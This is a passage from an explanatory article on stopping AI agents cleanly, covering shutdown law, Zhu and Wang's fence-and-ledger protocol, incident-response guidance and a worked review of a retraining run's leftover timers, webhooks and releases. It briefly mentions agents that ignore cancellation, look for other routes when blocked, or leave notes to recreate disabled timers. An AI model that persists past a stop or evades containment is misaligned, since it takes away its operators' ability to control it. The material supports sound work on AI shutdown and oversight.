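Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system. A minister can order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The AI Kill Switch Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop after a defined incident. S.B. 1047 would at least have addressed shared dependencies by requiring developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

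These provisions apply to models, systems and services. A message the agent left in another company's queue is none of these, so an operator could fully carry out such an order and still have leftover work. Perez finds that even where the law provides an effective halt, it does not cover the aftermath. Perez compares an agent to a chemical plant because a clean stop has to close each scheduled task and each instruction already sent.

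Control is also divided among the developer, the organisation using the agent and the companies whose computers it runs on. Each can halt a part, but none can halt all of it. Perez had two language models from different companies classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, people usually lacked the technical means to stop agents and physical machines, and the legal authority to stop harms such as fraud and deepfakes. The sample includes only incidents that people noticed and reported, so the percentage does not describe AI systems in general.

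### Why separate clean reports do not add up

If no single party controls all the work, asking each provider whether it still holds anything from the run can lead to the false conclusion that everything has stopped, even if every answer is true. In the example below, one provider forwards a message to another while the reviewer is checking both.

| Time | What happens | Messages at provider P | Messages at provider Q |
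|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | P sends its last message to Q and removes it from its own queue | 0 | 0 |
| 14:02:11 | P reports an empty queue | 0 | 0 |
| 14:02:12 | Q reports an empty queue | 0 | 0 |
| 14:02:14 | The message arrives at Q | 0 | 1 |
| 14:02:20 | Q carries out the instruction | 0 | 0 |

Better clocks would not help, because even if both providers had checked at exactly 14:02:12, the message was on the network and neither would have found it. Checking again after a minute helps only if somebody knows that no message can take longer than a minute to arrive. The reviewer lacks P's record that it sent a message and Q's record of what happened to it.

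A single provider's report can also miss work that is still running. NATS is a system that passes messages between programs. Santos-Grueiro shows that after an operator clears its stored messages, NATS can correctly report that none are stored or pending while a program is still working on a message it received earlier. That program can then publish a result that starts more work.

The stop order itself can also get lost, as the revocation notices did in the gateway test by Liu and colleagues. A draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, therefore tracks each order separately for each recipient. If a stop order goes to eight gateways and four confirm it, four of the eight entries stay open. The draft also notes that a missing acknowledgement does not prove that the order failed to arrive.

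Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem, *termination detection*, for decades. A computation spread over many machines has ended only when every process is idle and no message is in transit. Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method for detecting this in 1980. When a message makes an idle process start work, the process acknowledges that message only after it has finished the work and received acknowledgements of every message it has sent. Once the process that started the computation has received all its acknowledgements, the whole computation has ended. Other methods count messages sent and received, and can handle messages that arrive out of order.

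Zhu and Wang borrow termination detection's treatment of messages in transit, but they ask a different question. Termination detection would report the shared worker as active for as long as the forecast needs it, even if the retraining run could no longer cause anything. It could also report that a computation has ended when a timer is still due to start more work at 02:00.

### Zhu and Wang's protocol

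The protocol is designed to establish that one task's permission can no longer cause a new side effect, whatever else is still running. It needs a central ledger that records each task's permission with a version number. It also needs a list of every service, message channel and provider reachable by work under that permission. A stop then goes through four steps.

1. *Retire the permission.* The ledger marks the current version as retired and freezes the list of services, together with the list of messages already sent between them. From this moment nobody can issue, pass on or extend permission under the old version. Work that already has permission can still go ahead.
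2. *Place a fence at each provider.* Each provider begins to refuse any new action under the retired version, at the last point where it can still refuse.
3. *Account for what remains.* Every item that the provider accepted before its fence needs a receipt. Every message in transit needs a record of its outcome, which can be acceptance by a listed service, refusal by a fence, or expiry.
4. *Return a verdict.* Each provider signs a report, and a separate verifier combines the reports.

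The ledger cannot place all the fences at the instant it retires the permission, so some actions will arrive in between. Each provider only has to determine whether it accepted an action before or after its own fence, so the protocol does not compare clocks at different companies.

Each message sent has to be matched to the same message received, because the totals can be equal even when a message is missing. This happens if one message disappears and the network delivers another twice.

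### The worker that serves two tasks

Zhu and Wang describe a case in which a worker turns a stopped agent's reservation into a real transaction. The worker also has valid permission from another task, so shutting it down would be the wrong remedy.

In the retraining example, the agent reserves an additional server at 13:50 without paying for it, and at 13:52 it leaves an instruction for the shared worker to confirm the reservation. The engineer stops the run at 14:00. At 14:20 the worker reaches the instruction and confirms the reservation, so the company buys a server for a task that no longer exists. If the engineer had shut down the worker instead, the forecast would have stopped too.

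To prevent the worker from finishing the purchase under the forecast's permission, the protocol looks at the permission each item of work actually uses.

| Work held by the shared worker | Permission required | Result when the retraining permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the server reservation | Retraining | The cloud provider's fence refuses it |
| Clean a data file that both tasks need, begun for the retraining | Retraining or forecast | It can continue after a new check under the forecast's permission |
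| Publish a report that combines both results | Retraining and forecast | It cannot continue |

The data cleaning doesn't automatically come under the forecast's permission. Once somebody has authorised it again, the ledger has to replace the old permission with the new one in a single step. The remaining work must stay exactly the same and may not gain any wider effect. Any jobs the cleaning has started need their own check.

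The outcome also depends on when the worker confirms the reservation. Suppose the ledger retires the permission at 14:00:00 and the cloud provider's fence is in place at 14:00:05. If the worker confirms at 14:00:03, the provider accepts, the company pays, and the purchase needs a receipt. If the worker confirms at 14:00:08, the provider refuses. The run can become quiescent in both cases, but in the first the company has bought a server it didn't want.

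### Quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate

The verifier returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When the verifier returns it | An example from the retraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The list is complete, every fence is in place, and every item and message has an acceptable outcome | The queue, storage and cloud services have all submitted full reports that agree |
| Not quiescent | Reliable evidence shows something that can still act, or that acted after a fence | The queue's report lists the deletion message as waiting |
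| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory, and nothing is known to be active | The cloud provider has not confirmed its fence |

A known problem takes precedence over missing evidence. If the deletion message is still waiting and the cloud provider has also failed to answer, the verdict is "not quiescent", because no answer from the provider would remove the message. Waiting does not turn either negative verdict into a positive one. After a week of silence, an operator may decide to accept the remaining risk, but the verdict stays "indeterminate".

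After a "quiescent" verdict, programs may still be running, the task may not have reached its goal, and its effects may remain in place. Work that a provider accepted before its fence may also finish later. If the cloud provider made its last permission check when it accepted the order for the rented server at 13:59, the protocol treats that order as already committed. The verdict could be "quiescent" at 14:03, and the server would still appear at 14:05. The provider may be willing to cancel the order in those two minutes, so a reviewer should read the receipts even when the verdict is good.

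### The tests

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the protocol on one machine, with a ledger stored in a file and a separate process as the worker. They defined 17 cases and the correct result of each, and the program produced that result in all 17.

In the central comparison, the worker scheduled a side effect before the researchers intervened, then acknowledged the cancellation and attempted the side effect anyway. The researchers varied only what else they had done to stop it.

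| Intervention | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Cancellation and a retired permission, without a fence | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, a retired permission and a fence | Refused in 2 of 2 |

The worker had scheduled the same effect in every case, so the comparison indicates that the fence caused the refusal. Retiring the permission was not enough by itself, because that only prevents new permissions and this effect already had one. The fence also worked in two further cases, one after the ledger restarted and one against a process that had opened the ledger before the stop and still had the old information.

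In other tests of the verdicts, two cases with missing evidence came out as "indeterminate", and two with an open task or a message in transit came out as "not quiescent". In another case, work could continue after moving from one task's permission to another's.

The researchers also wrote a separate checker that shares no code with the main program. It agreed with all 17 results. They then altered the records in 44 ways, for instance by moving a message's send time to after the stop, and recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have exposed the change. The checker rejected all 44, so it was detecting contradictions between events and not just damaged files.

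The tests used no real provider. The program made no network requests, and each "side effect" was a harmless entry in a file. Labels such as MCP or A2A on some cases describe the kind of service the case imitates. Each intervention had only one or two cases, with results fixed in advance, so the tests show only that the program follows its design. They don't show that a cloud company could install such a fence, or how long a stop would take across several companies.

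Santos-Grueiro provides evidence from real software, though only for one provider at a time. Kafka is a widely used system that stores streams of records on servers called *brokers*. In a test deployment, Santos-Grueiro paused a write request just after Kafka had authorised it, then withdrew the permission. Every broker applied the withdrawal, but Kafka still stored the record when the request resumed.

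Santos-Grueiro then added a fence that blocks new requests under the withdrawn permission and does not report the withdrawal as complete until earlier requests have finished. This closed the gap for the type of write in the study, without blocking unrelated requests. The paused request could still store its record, but only before the operator was told that the permission was gone.

### How much depends on a complete list

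Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never returns a false "quiescent" verdict if providers enforce their fences and report honestly, each item of work carries a correct record of the permission it used, and the list names every service the agent's work can reach. The last assumption is the most likely to fail with an agent.

If a listed service provides no information, the result is "indeterminate", and the reviewer at least knows where to look. If a service is missing from the list, the verifier cannot detect that its report is missing, and may return "quiescent" while that service is still working. In the retraining example, the webhook is covered if the storage service is on the list, even though the agent created the webhook during the run. If the agent has opened an account with a second cloud company, a report from the first company will not reveal that account.

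The Kafka case shows that even a specialist can easily leave something out. Santos-Grueiro's original model of Kafka ended when every broker had applied the withdrawal, and it was correct up to that point. But it omitted the period between authorising a request and storing the record, when the late write happened. A proof covers only the paths in the model, so somebody has to test the real system for paths the model leaves out.

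Keeping the list up to date is easier if the agent can act only through channels that record what it does. Lu proposes a record of tasks and schedules for a shutdown program to use, and an independent verifier that checks after the shutdown whether the related work has ended. Work that other agents started using information from the stopped agent may also need to end. Even with good records, a shutdown can stop only activity that the operator still controls.

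A verifier cannot confirm that all work has stopped at a service that offers no list of pending work, no fence, no reliable expiry time and no final receipt. The service may hold nothing from the stopped run, or it may hold a delayed callback that will make a payment tomorrow, and these cases look identical from outside. Because the evidence is the same, a verifier must either risk returning "quiescent" while a callback is pending or withhold that verdict even when nothing is. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can avoid both errors, so the protocol returns "indeterminate".

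Many current services would probably fall into this group, at least in part. Zhu and Wang do not accept an acknowledged cancellation under MCP or A2A as proof that the work has ended. A company that uses several of these services should expect "indeterminate" to be a common answer. The protocol may mainly help such a company see which provider's evidence is missing. The company can then prefer providers that offer a fence or a final receipt when choosing which ones an agent may use.

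### Bounded Agent Closure

Zhu and Wang compare their protocol with Bounded Agent Closure, a framework from the RISU Institute for decommissioning AI agents. They say the framework sorts evidence into authority, execution, commitment and operational state, and checks whether the submitted evidence meets a specification declared in advance. Authority and execution roughly match two meanings of "stopped" above, the end of permission and the end of computation.

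Bounded Agent Closure and Zhu and Wang's protocol differ mainly in who carries out the stop. Bounded Agent Closure assesses evidence after somebody else has shut the agent down and collected the records. The protocol itself retires the permission, has the fences installed and gathers matching reports from the providers. It could therefore produce the evidence that Bounded Agent Closure assesses.

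A company that already has its own shutdown procedure might find the framework easier to adopt, because it would not have to change how its providers enforce permissions. But checking submitted evidence cannot stop a late payment, so the company would still need fences for actions it must block. It would also still need a complete list of services, since evidence can meet a specification that omits a provider where work is still running.

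## How reviewers find, settle and record leftover work

Most companies lack the fences and signed reports that Zhu and Wang's protocol needs, so their reviewers use logs, status pages and cancel functions to settle leftover work one item at a time.

### The order of the review

Some steps destroy evidence or start new work if somebody takes them too early, so the order matters.

1. *Preserve the records.* Copy the harness's log, the process lists and any delivery logs that will soon expire.
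2. *Prevent new starts.* Switch off timers, schedules, webhooks and automatic merges, and block new requests from the agent's account.
3. *List the leftover work*, using both the harness's log and the records of every machine and provider the agent used.
4. *Cancel what nobody wants*, starting with whatever will commit soonest.
5. *Ask again* until each item reaches a final state.
6. *Decide what to do with the rest.*
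7. *Approve or refuse a restart.*

Preventing new starts comes early because an active schedule or account could add work while the reviewer is still listing and cancelling.

The reviewer may have little time for the first step. In the retraining example, the rented server starts costing money at 14:05 and the release goes out at 14:10, so the reviewer can't copy every disk. The reviewer only needs to save what the later steps would destroy, mainly the log, the process lists and the operation identifiers. If the agent is still doing damage, somebody should stop it at once, even if some evidence is lost.

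The same order is standard for ordinary break-ins. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, a joint advisory by five countries, recommends that responders first collect logs and other data, then act without alerting the intruder. Secrecy matters less here, because a timer runs the same way whether or not anyone is monitoring it. But an agent that is still running may look for another route when its calls start to fail.

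Reviewers usually have to go through steps 2 to 5 more than once. For example, cancelling the rented server may reveal a disk that came with it, and the disk then needs its own check.

### Official and academic procedures

The US government published advice on such incidents in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes from the country's standards institute, its signals intelligence agency and its civilian cybersecurity agency. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Three of them match steps in the review:

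- *Practice 5:* collect, retain and analyse evidence.
- *Practice 6:* mitigate and shut down undesired activity.
- *Practice 7:* verify and strengthen containment before resuming the agents' activity.

The agencies want organisations to apply all ten practices throughout an incident, so the numbering is not a strict sequence.

The practices on preparation give more specific advice about leftover work. Organisations should identify and restrict *persistence mechanisms*, which could let an agent's activity continue, on outside systems as well as their own. They should also build ways to end activity quickly and set up a channel for reports from outsiders. An outsider may well be the first to notice leftover work, such as when unwanted callbacks arrive at another company's server.

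Much leftover work falls outside the guidance because the agencies define an incident as significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. NSA (2026) gives the example of an agent that moves sensitive data to an unauthorised system. A nightly timer that the engineer asked for and then forgot would not count, although a reviewer would look for it in the same way.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May with more than 400 participants and lists future work, which includes updating NIST's general guide to incident response and clarifying the responsibilities of companies that develop, deploy and use models. Until that work is done, a company whose agent uses several providers has to agree with each of them on who cancels what.

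Hema Raju Barri and Chandana Charitha Peddinti presented a stricter sequence at an IEEE workshop. According to AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026), their teardown has five phases: tree revocation, root cancellation, child cancellation, storage fencing and a receipt as evidence of termination. The "tree" is presumably the agent and everything it delegated to.

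Revoking permissions first should keep the tree from growing while the cancellations go out. But the storage fence comes only after both rounds of cancellation, so a child agent could still change a file before then if it ignores its cancellation and its write no longer needs the revoked permission. Zhu and Wang place their fences right after retiring the permission, which seems safer.

### Coordinated shutdown and an independent verifier

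A November 2026 design by Lu, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, divides the task between two programs. A *shutdown controller* ends the work, and an *independent verifier* checks that it has ended. Lu wrote for people who test AI agents and may relax some safeguards to see how an agent behaves, but other reviewers can use the same division.

The controller uses the protected record of the agents' work to cancel running and pending tasks, switch off schedules and revoke access. It does this for the agents that help run a test as well as those being tested. It also disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work.

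The verifier then looks for running processes, pending tasks and access that still works. Neither the agents nor the controller can change the verifier's criteria or records, so a fault in the controller cannot also hide the evidence. The verifier records what it checked, what it found and what it could not resolve. If somebody later changes the configuration, the check has to be repeated.

Lu argues that a fairly simple verifier can check a capable agent, because checking whether a program is running is easier than doing the agent's task. This is true of items already on the list, but finding an unrecorded item is much harder because the reviewer has to imagine what the agent might have done. Lu presents the patterns as a design and reports no tests of them.

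In a small company, one person can cancel the leftover work and another can check the result, without new software. The second person should start from the providers' own pages, because the first person's notes would leave out anything that person missed.

### Why the list needs two sources

The harness's log and the providers' records can each miss an item. In the retraining example, suppose the harness's log shows that the agent ran a script called `publish.sh` at 13:58, but not that the script pushed a release tag. Only the code-hosting service has a record of that tag. The local test program is in the harness's log but not in any provider's records.

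| Where an item appears | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| In both | The provider received the request | Match the two entries by operation identifier and take the status from the provider |
| Only in the harness's log | The request never arrived, the provider's entry has expired, or the work is on the company's own machines | Look for the effect itself, and search again later |
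| Only in the provider's records | A script, trigger or second agent sent the request, or a person used the same account | Find the program that sent it, and ask the other users of the account |
| In neither | The agent used another account, or a service that keeps no list | Check bills, network logs, and changes to files and settings |

Timestamps alone are a poor way to match entries. If an agent orders two identical servers within a second and one order fails, the reviewer needs the identifiers to tell which order succeeded.

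Work that appears in neither source is the hardest to find. Zhu and Wang include reservations, open sessions and retry records among the things that can carry an agent's authority. These need not appear as running processes, and a reservation may not appear on a bill until somebody uses it. A reviewer can find saved instructions and changed settings by comparing the current files with a copy from before the run.

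Two sources are also less useful if one depends on the other. Some companies fill their central log by copying entries from the provider. If the provider omits an operation, it will be missing from the central log too, so a match between the two doesn't show that either is complete.

### How long silence must last

When nothing happens for an hour after a stop, people tend to relax. But silence is evidence only if leftover work would have become visible by then. For each possible item, a reviewer can work out the minimum wait:

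*waiting time = time until the latest possible start + longest time from start to first visible sign + delay before the sign appears in the records*

Suppose the engineer stopped the retraining run at 14:00 on a Monday, and the nightly timer is due at 02:00 with a random delay of up to 30 minutes. Before 02:00, a reviewer would see no new run whether the timer was on or off. The latest start is 02:30 on Tuesday, so a reviewer who watches the process list can draw a conclusion shortly after that. If the training takes six hours and the reviewer watches only the folder of finished models, the wait lasts until 08:30, which is 18.5 hours after the stop.

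The table applies the calculation to several kinds of work from the earlier sections, with the same stop at 14:00 on Monday.

| Possible leftover work | How long it can stay silent | When silence starts to mean something |
|---|---|---|
| Backup task that waits for five minutes without a signal, last received at 13:59:40 | 5 minutes | Monday, 14:04:40 |
| OpenAI batch submitted at 13:55 | 24 hours | Tuesday, 13:55 |
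| GitHub job queued at 13:59 for a company runner that is off | 24 hours | Tuesday, 13:59 |
| Stripe callback that failed at 13:57 | Up to 3 days | Thursday, 13:57 |
| Amazon SQS message sent at 13:50, with default storage time and no worker running | 4 days | Friday, 13:50 |
| GitHub deployment that waits for approval | 30 days | After 30 days |
| Webhook that reports changes to the training data | No limit | Never |

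The waiting times in a chain of events add up. Suppose a new file reaches the storage service at 15:30 on Monday, and the service retries a failed callback for three days. The last attempt succeeds at 15:30 on Thursday, and the receiving program puts the message in a queue that keeps it for four days. The evaluation could start as late as 15:30 on the following Monday, a week after the upload. If there are several separate items, the reviewer waits only as long as the longest chain takes.

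If an event has no schedule, a reviewer can only estimate. If the training data changes once a week on average, at random times, the probability that a working webhook stays silent for *t* days is e^(−t/7). For one hour this is 99.4%, so an hour of silence is almost no evidence about whether the webhook is still active. The probability falls to 5% only after three weeks. The estimate fails if the changes follow a pattern, such as an upload on the first of every month.

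Time counts only while the work could have acted, which excludes hours when the office server or the queue's workers are off. The reviewer should also check that the records still capture activity, for example by running a harmless command and confirming that it appears in the log.

Removing a trigger and confirming that it is gone is usually quicker than waiting for it to fire. Reviewers wait only for work that they can neither list nor block.

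A status from the provider is better evidence than no response, but it can still change after a cancellation. Reviewers can reasonably check both the status and the actual effect after one minute, after ten minutes and on the next day.

### Four outcomes for an item

| Outcome | When it is suitable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel it | Nobody wants the effect, it has not committed, and stopping halfway does no harm | The effect commits before the cancellation arrives |
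| Let it finish | Somebody wants the result, or stopping halfway would be worse | The result starts another step that nobody wants |
| Compensate | An unwanted effect has committed, and a new action can offset it | The new action fails, happens twice or causes damage of its own |
| Hand it to a named owner | The item will outlast the review, or the decision needs knowledge that the reviewer lacks | The owner forgets, leaves or has no access |

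*Compensation* is a later action, such as refunding a payment, that offsets an effect that can no longer be cancelled. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes making it a routine part of ending an agent. The proposed system would cancel requests in progress, revoke tokens, close sessions and save a final record. For any call it could not cancel, it would record a compensating action or a limited plan for dealing with the effect.

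Compensation rarely fully restores the earlier situation. After a refund, the customer's statement shows two transactions, and the money may take days to arrive. A correction email reaches people who have already read the first message. The reviewer should confirm that the original effect happened, because an apology for an email that never arrived would confuse its recipient. The compensating action is also a side effect, so it needs its own idempotency key and entry in the list.

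*“Canceled” Doesn’t Mean It Didn’t Happen* (Bartak, 2026) distinguishes compensation from *restoration*, which puts back an earlier value. Restoration can erase other people's work. Suppose an agent changes a customer's delivery address from A to B, and the customer then changes it to C. A reviewer who restores A overwrites the customer's correction.

To prevent this, the database can give each record a version number that rises with every change. Suppose the agent's change produced version 8. The reviewer asks the database to restore A only if the record is still at that version. The customer's change has produced version 9, so the database rejects the request. Bartak stresses that the database must make this check as part of the write. If the reviewer's program first reads the version and then writes separately, the customer can change the address in between.

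An item without a specific owner tends to stay unsettled. The owner should be a person rather than a department, and should have permission to cancel the item and a deadline for reporting back.

### When stopping everything does harm

Suppose a database stores 1,000,000 customer addresses, each as a single piece of text, and an agent is splitting them into street, town and postcode. It works in 100 batches of 10,000. Each batch is a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all.

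Somebody kills everything at 14:00, when the agent has finished 40 batches and is partway through the next. The database undoes the unfinished batch, leaving 400,000 addresses in the new format and 600,000 in the old one. The company's shipping program can read either format but not a mixture, so it prints blank labels for some customers.

If the finished addresses are correct, the reviewer should probably let the other 60 batches run while somebody watches. If the script has been putting the town in the postcode field, every further batch corrupts more addresses, so the reviewer should stop the script between batches, pause shipping, and reverse the 40 finished batches with a version check on each record. Restoring the whole database from that morning's backup would be simpler, but it would delete every order placed since then.

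This decision depends on whether the changes so far are correct, which a kill switch can't check. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, recommends preparing a decision tree in advance. It should show what the company can isolate without breaking its live systems, and what it would lose by doing nothing.

### The retraining run, settled

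A reviewer might start the review at 14:01 and block the agent's account at 14:04. The reviewer works from a separate responder identity, so the block does not affect the review.

| Item | Evidence consulted | State found | What the reviewer did | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented server | The provider's operation status and its lists of servers and disks | Order still running at 14:03 | Cancelled the order, then deleted a disk that the provider had already created | A small charge may appear on the bill |
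| Nightly timer | Timer lists for every account on the office server | Due at 02:00 | Disabled it at 14:06; the log showed no start that night | A colleague could enable it again |
| Webhook | The storage service's settings and delivery log; the evaluation program's log | Active; an earlier callback at 13:57 had received no reply | Disabled it at 14:07 and gave the engineer the follow-up | Unknown whether the callback at 13:57 started an evaluation |
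| Release tag | Harness's log, workflow runs, public package list | Deployment job running at 14:09 | Cancelled the workflow run too late, then withdrew the new version at 14:16 | Four people had downloaded it |
| Queue message | The queue's contents with the worker paused; the dead-letter queue | Waiting | Removed the message and restarted the worker after four minutes | None found; the old model's files are intact |
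| Local test program | Process list and results file | Running | Ended its process group; a second list confirmed it | None found |
| Data-cleaning program | Process list on the office server; files at the storage service | Running | Let it finish; the block made the upload fail at 15:30, and the engineer kept the file | Nobody has checked the cleaned data |
| Cluster job | Slurm's job list, with dependencies | 12 tasks finished, 8 running, 20 waiting | Put the dependent job on hold, let the tasks finish and handed both to the engineer | The new model may be worse than the old one |

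The reviewer found the release too late to stop it because they started with only one source, the harness's log. The log mentioned `publish.sh` but no release, and the reviewer didn't open the list of workflow runs until 14:09. By then the package service had accepted the upload, so cancelling the workflow run had no effect on it. The reviewer could have checked the providers with the shortest commit times straight after saving the log, which might have taken less than a minute.

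### Writing down "unknown"

The evaluation program restarted at 14:00, and its log from before then is missing. Nobody can tell from these records what became of the callback at 13:57. The entry might read:

> A callback was sent at 13:57, and no reply was recorded. The receiver's log begins at 14:00, so it is unknown whether an evaluation ran. R. Haas owns this item. The next check is on Thursday at 14:00, after the last possible retry.

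Some forms offer only "done" and "failed", and either guess can do harm. If the reviewer writes "failed", a colleague may send the callback again and start a second evaluation, but if the reviewer writes "done", nobody will look for the first evaluation. When a message's delivery is uncertain, Bartak advises keeping that status, checking with the service that sent the message, and blocking any automatic resend.

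Entries should describe what the reviewer observed, such as "the provider accepted the cancellation at 14:03", because a conclusion such as "the server is cancelled" may turn out to be wrong. Each entry should also name the account the reviewer used, because a query from an account with limited rights can return an empty list while the work is still running.

When better evidence arrives, the reviewer should add a new entry and keep the old one. Liu and colleagues built this rule into the monitor for their revocation tests. A late confirmation can show that the block now works, but the monitor keeps its record that forbidden calls got through earlier. If a reviewer overwrote the earlier entry, nobody would know to look for the changes those calls made.

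### Approving or refusing a restart

Lu recommends that, before restarting a test, evaluators check the configuration and review any persistent state that the new run will reuse. An agent's saved notes might describe the retraining as a nightly job and include an instruction to recreate the timer if it is missing. A new run that reads those notes could recreate the timer, even though the reviewer disabled it on purpose.

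The new run should have a new identity, because if the company unblocks the old account, a forgotten program that has been retrying its upload all night may succeed. An unsettled item justifies refusing a restart only if it could interfere with the new run. In the example, the evaluation that may have started at 13:57 could write to the same results table that the new run uses to choose a model. The reviewer can refuse a restart until Thursday, or approve one on Tuesday with a separate results table.

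The reviewer should also ask whether the problem could happen again. For the retraining run, a rule that prevents the agent's account from starting a release could strengthen containment in the sense of practice 7.

### What to prepare before the run

If each run has its own account or session label, the reviewer can search a provider's records for everything that run did there. Saul recommends listing all such roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before an incident. Queue workers and release pipelines don't use the run's identity, so the harness should also write the run's name into each message and code change.

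*Tags on created resources.* A *tag* is a label on a server, disk or other resource, here giving the name of the run and its owner. Agents may omit tags, so it is better for the provider to refuse to create untagged resources. A disk or network address that the provider creates along with a server may not inherit the server's tag, so the reviewer should check for these separately.

A company can set test servers to shut down after 24 hours and webhooks to expire after a week, unless somebody renews them. The webhook's entry in the waiting-time table then changes from "never" to a date. Expiry can cut off useful work, so the owner needs a warning. It also works only while the program that enforces it is running, so a reviewer should test that it is.

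NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. If the retraining ran on its own temporary machine, deleting the machine would end every local program and timer on it, but the queue message, the webhook and the release tag would remain.

*Rehearsed stops.* The same agencies recommend drills. AI in Testing Daily describes a simple test in which an agent starts a database write with an artificial three-second delay. The tester cancels after one second, then watches the database and the process list for four seconds. The test passes if no write appears and every child process has ended. Four seconds is long enough to catch the write, which was due two seconds after the cancellation, but too short to catch a message that a queue returns after 30 seconds.

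A fuller rehearsal covers the slower mechanisms. One person has an agent leave behind harmless items, such as a timer that adds a line to a file and a webhook that calls a test address. A second person carries out the review without knowing what the items are. Any items the second person misses show which records are incomplete, and the rehearsal also shows how long the search takes. In the example, a release takes 12 minutes from push to publication, and the reviewer needed nine minutes after the stop to find it. A company with those figures should require approval before each release, because its reviewers may not be fast enough to stop one.
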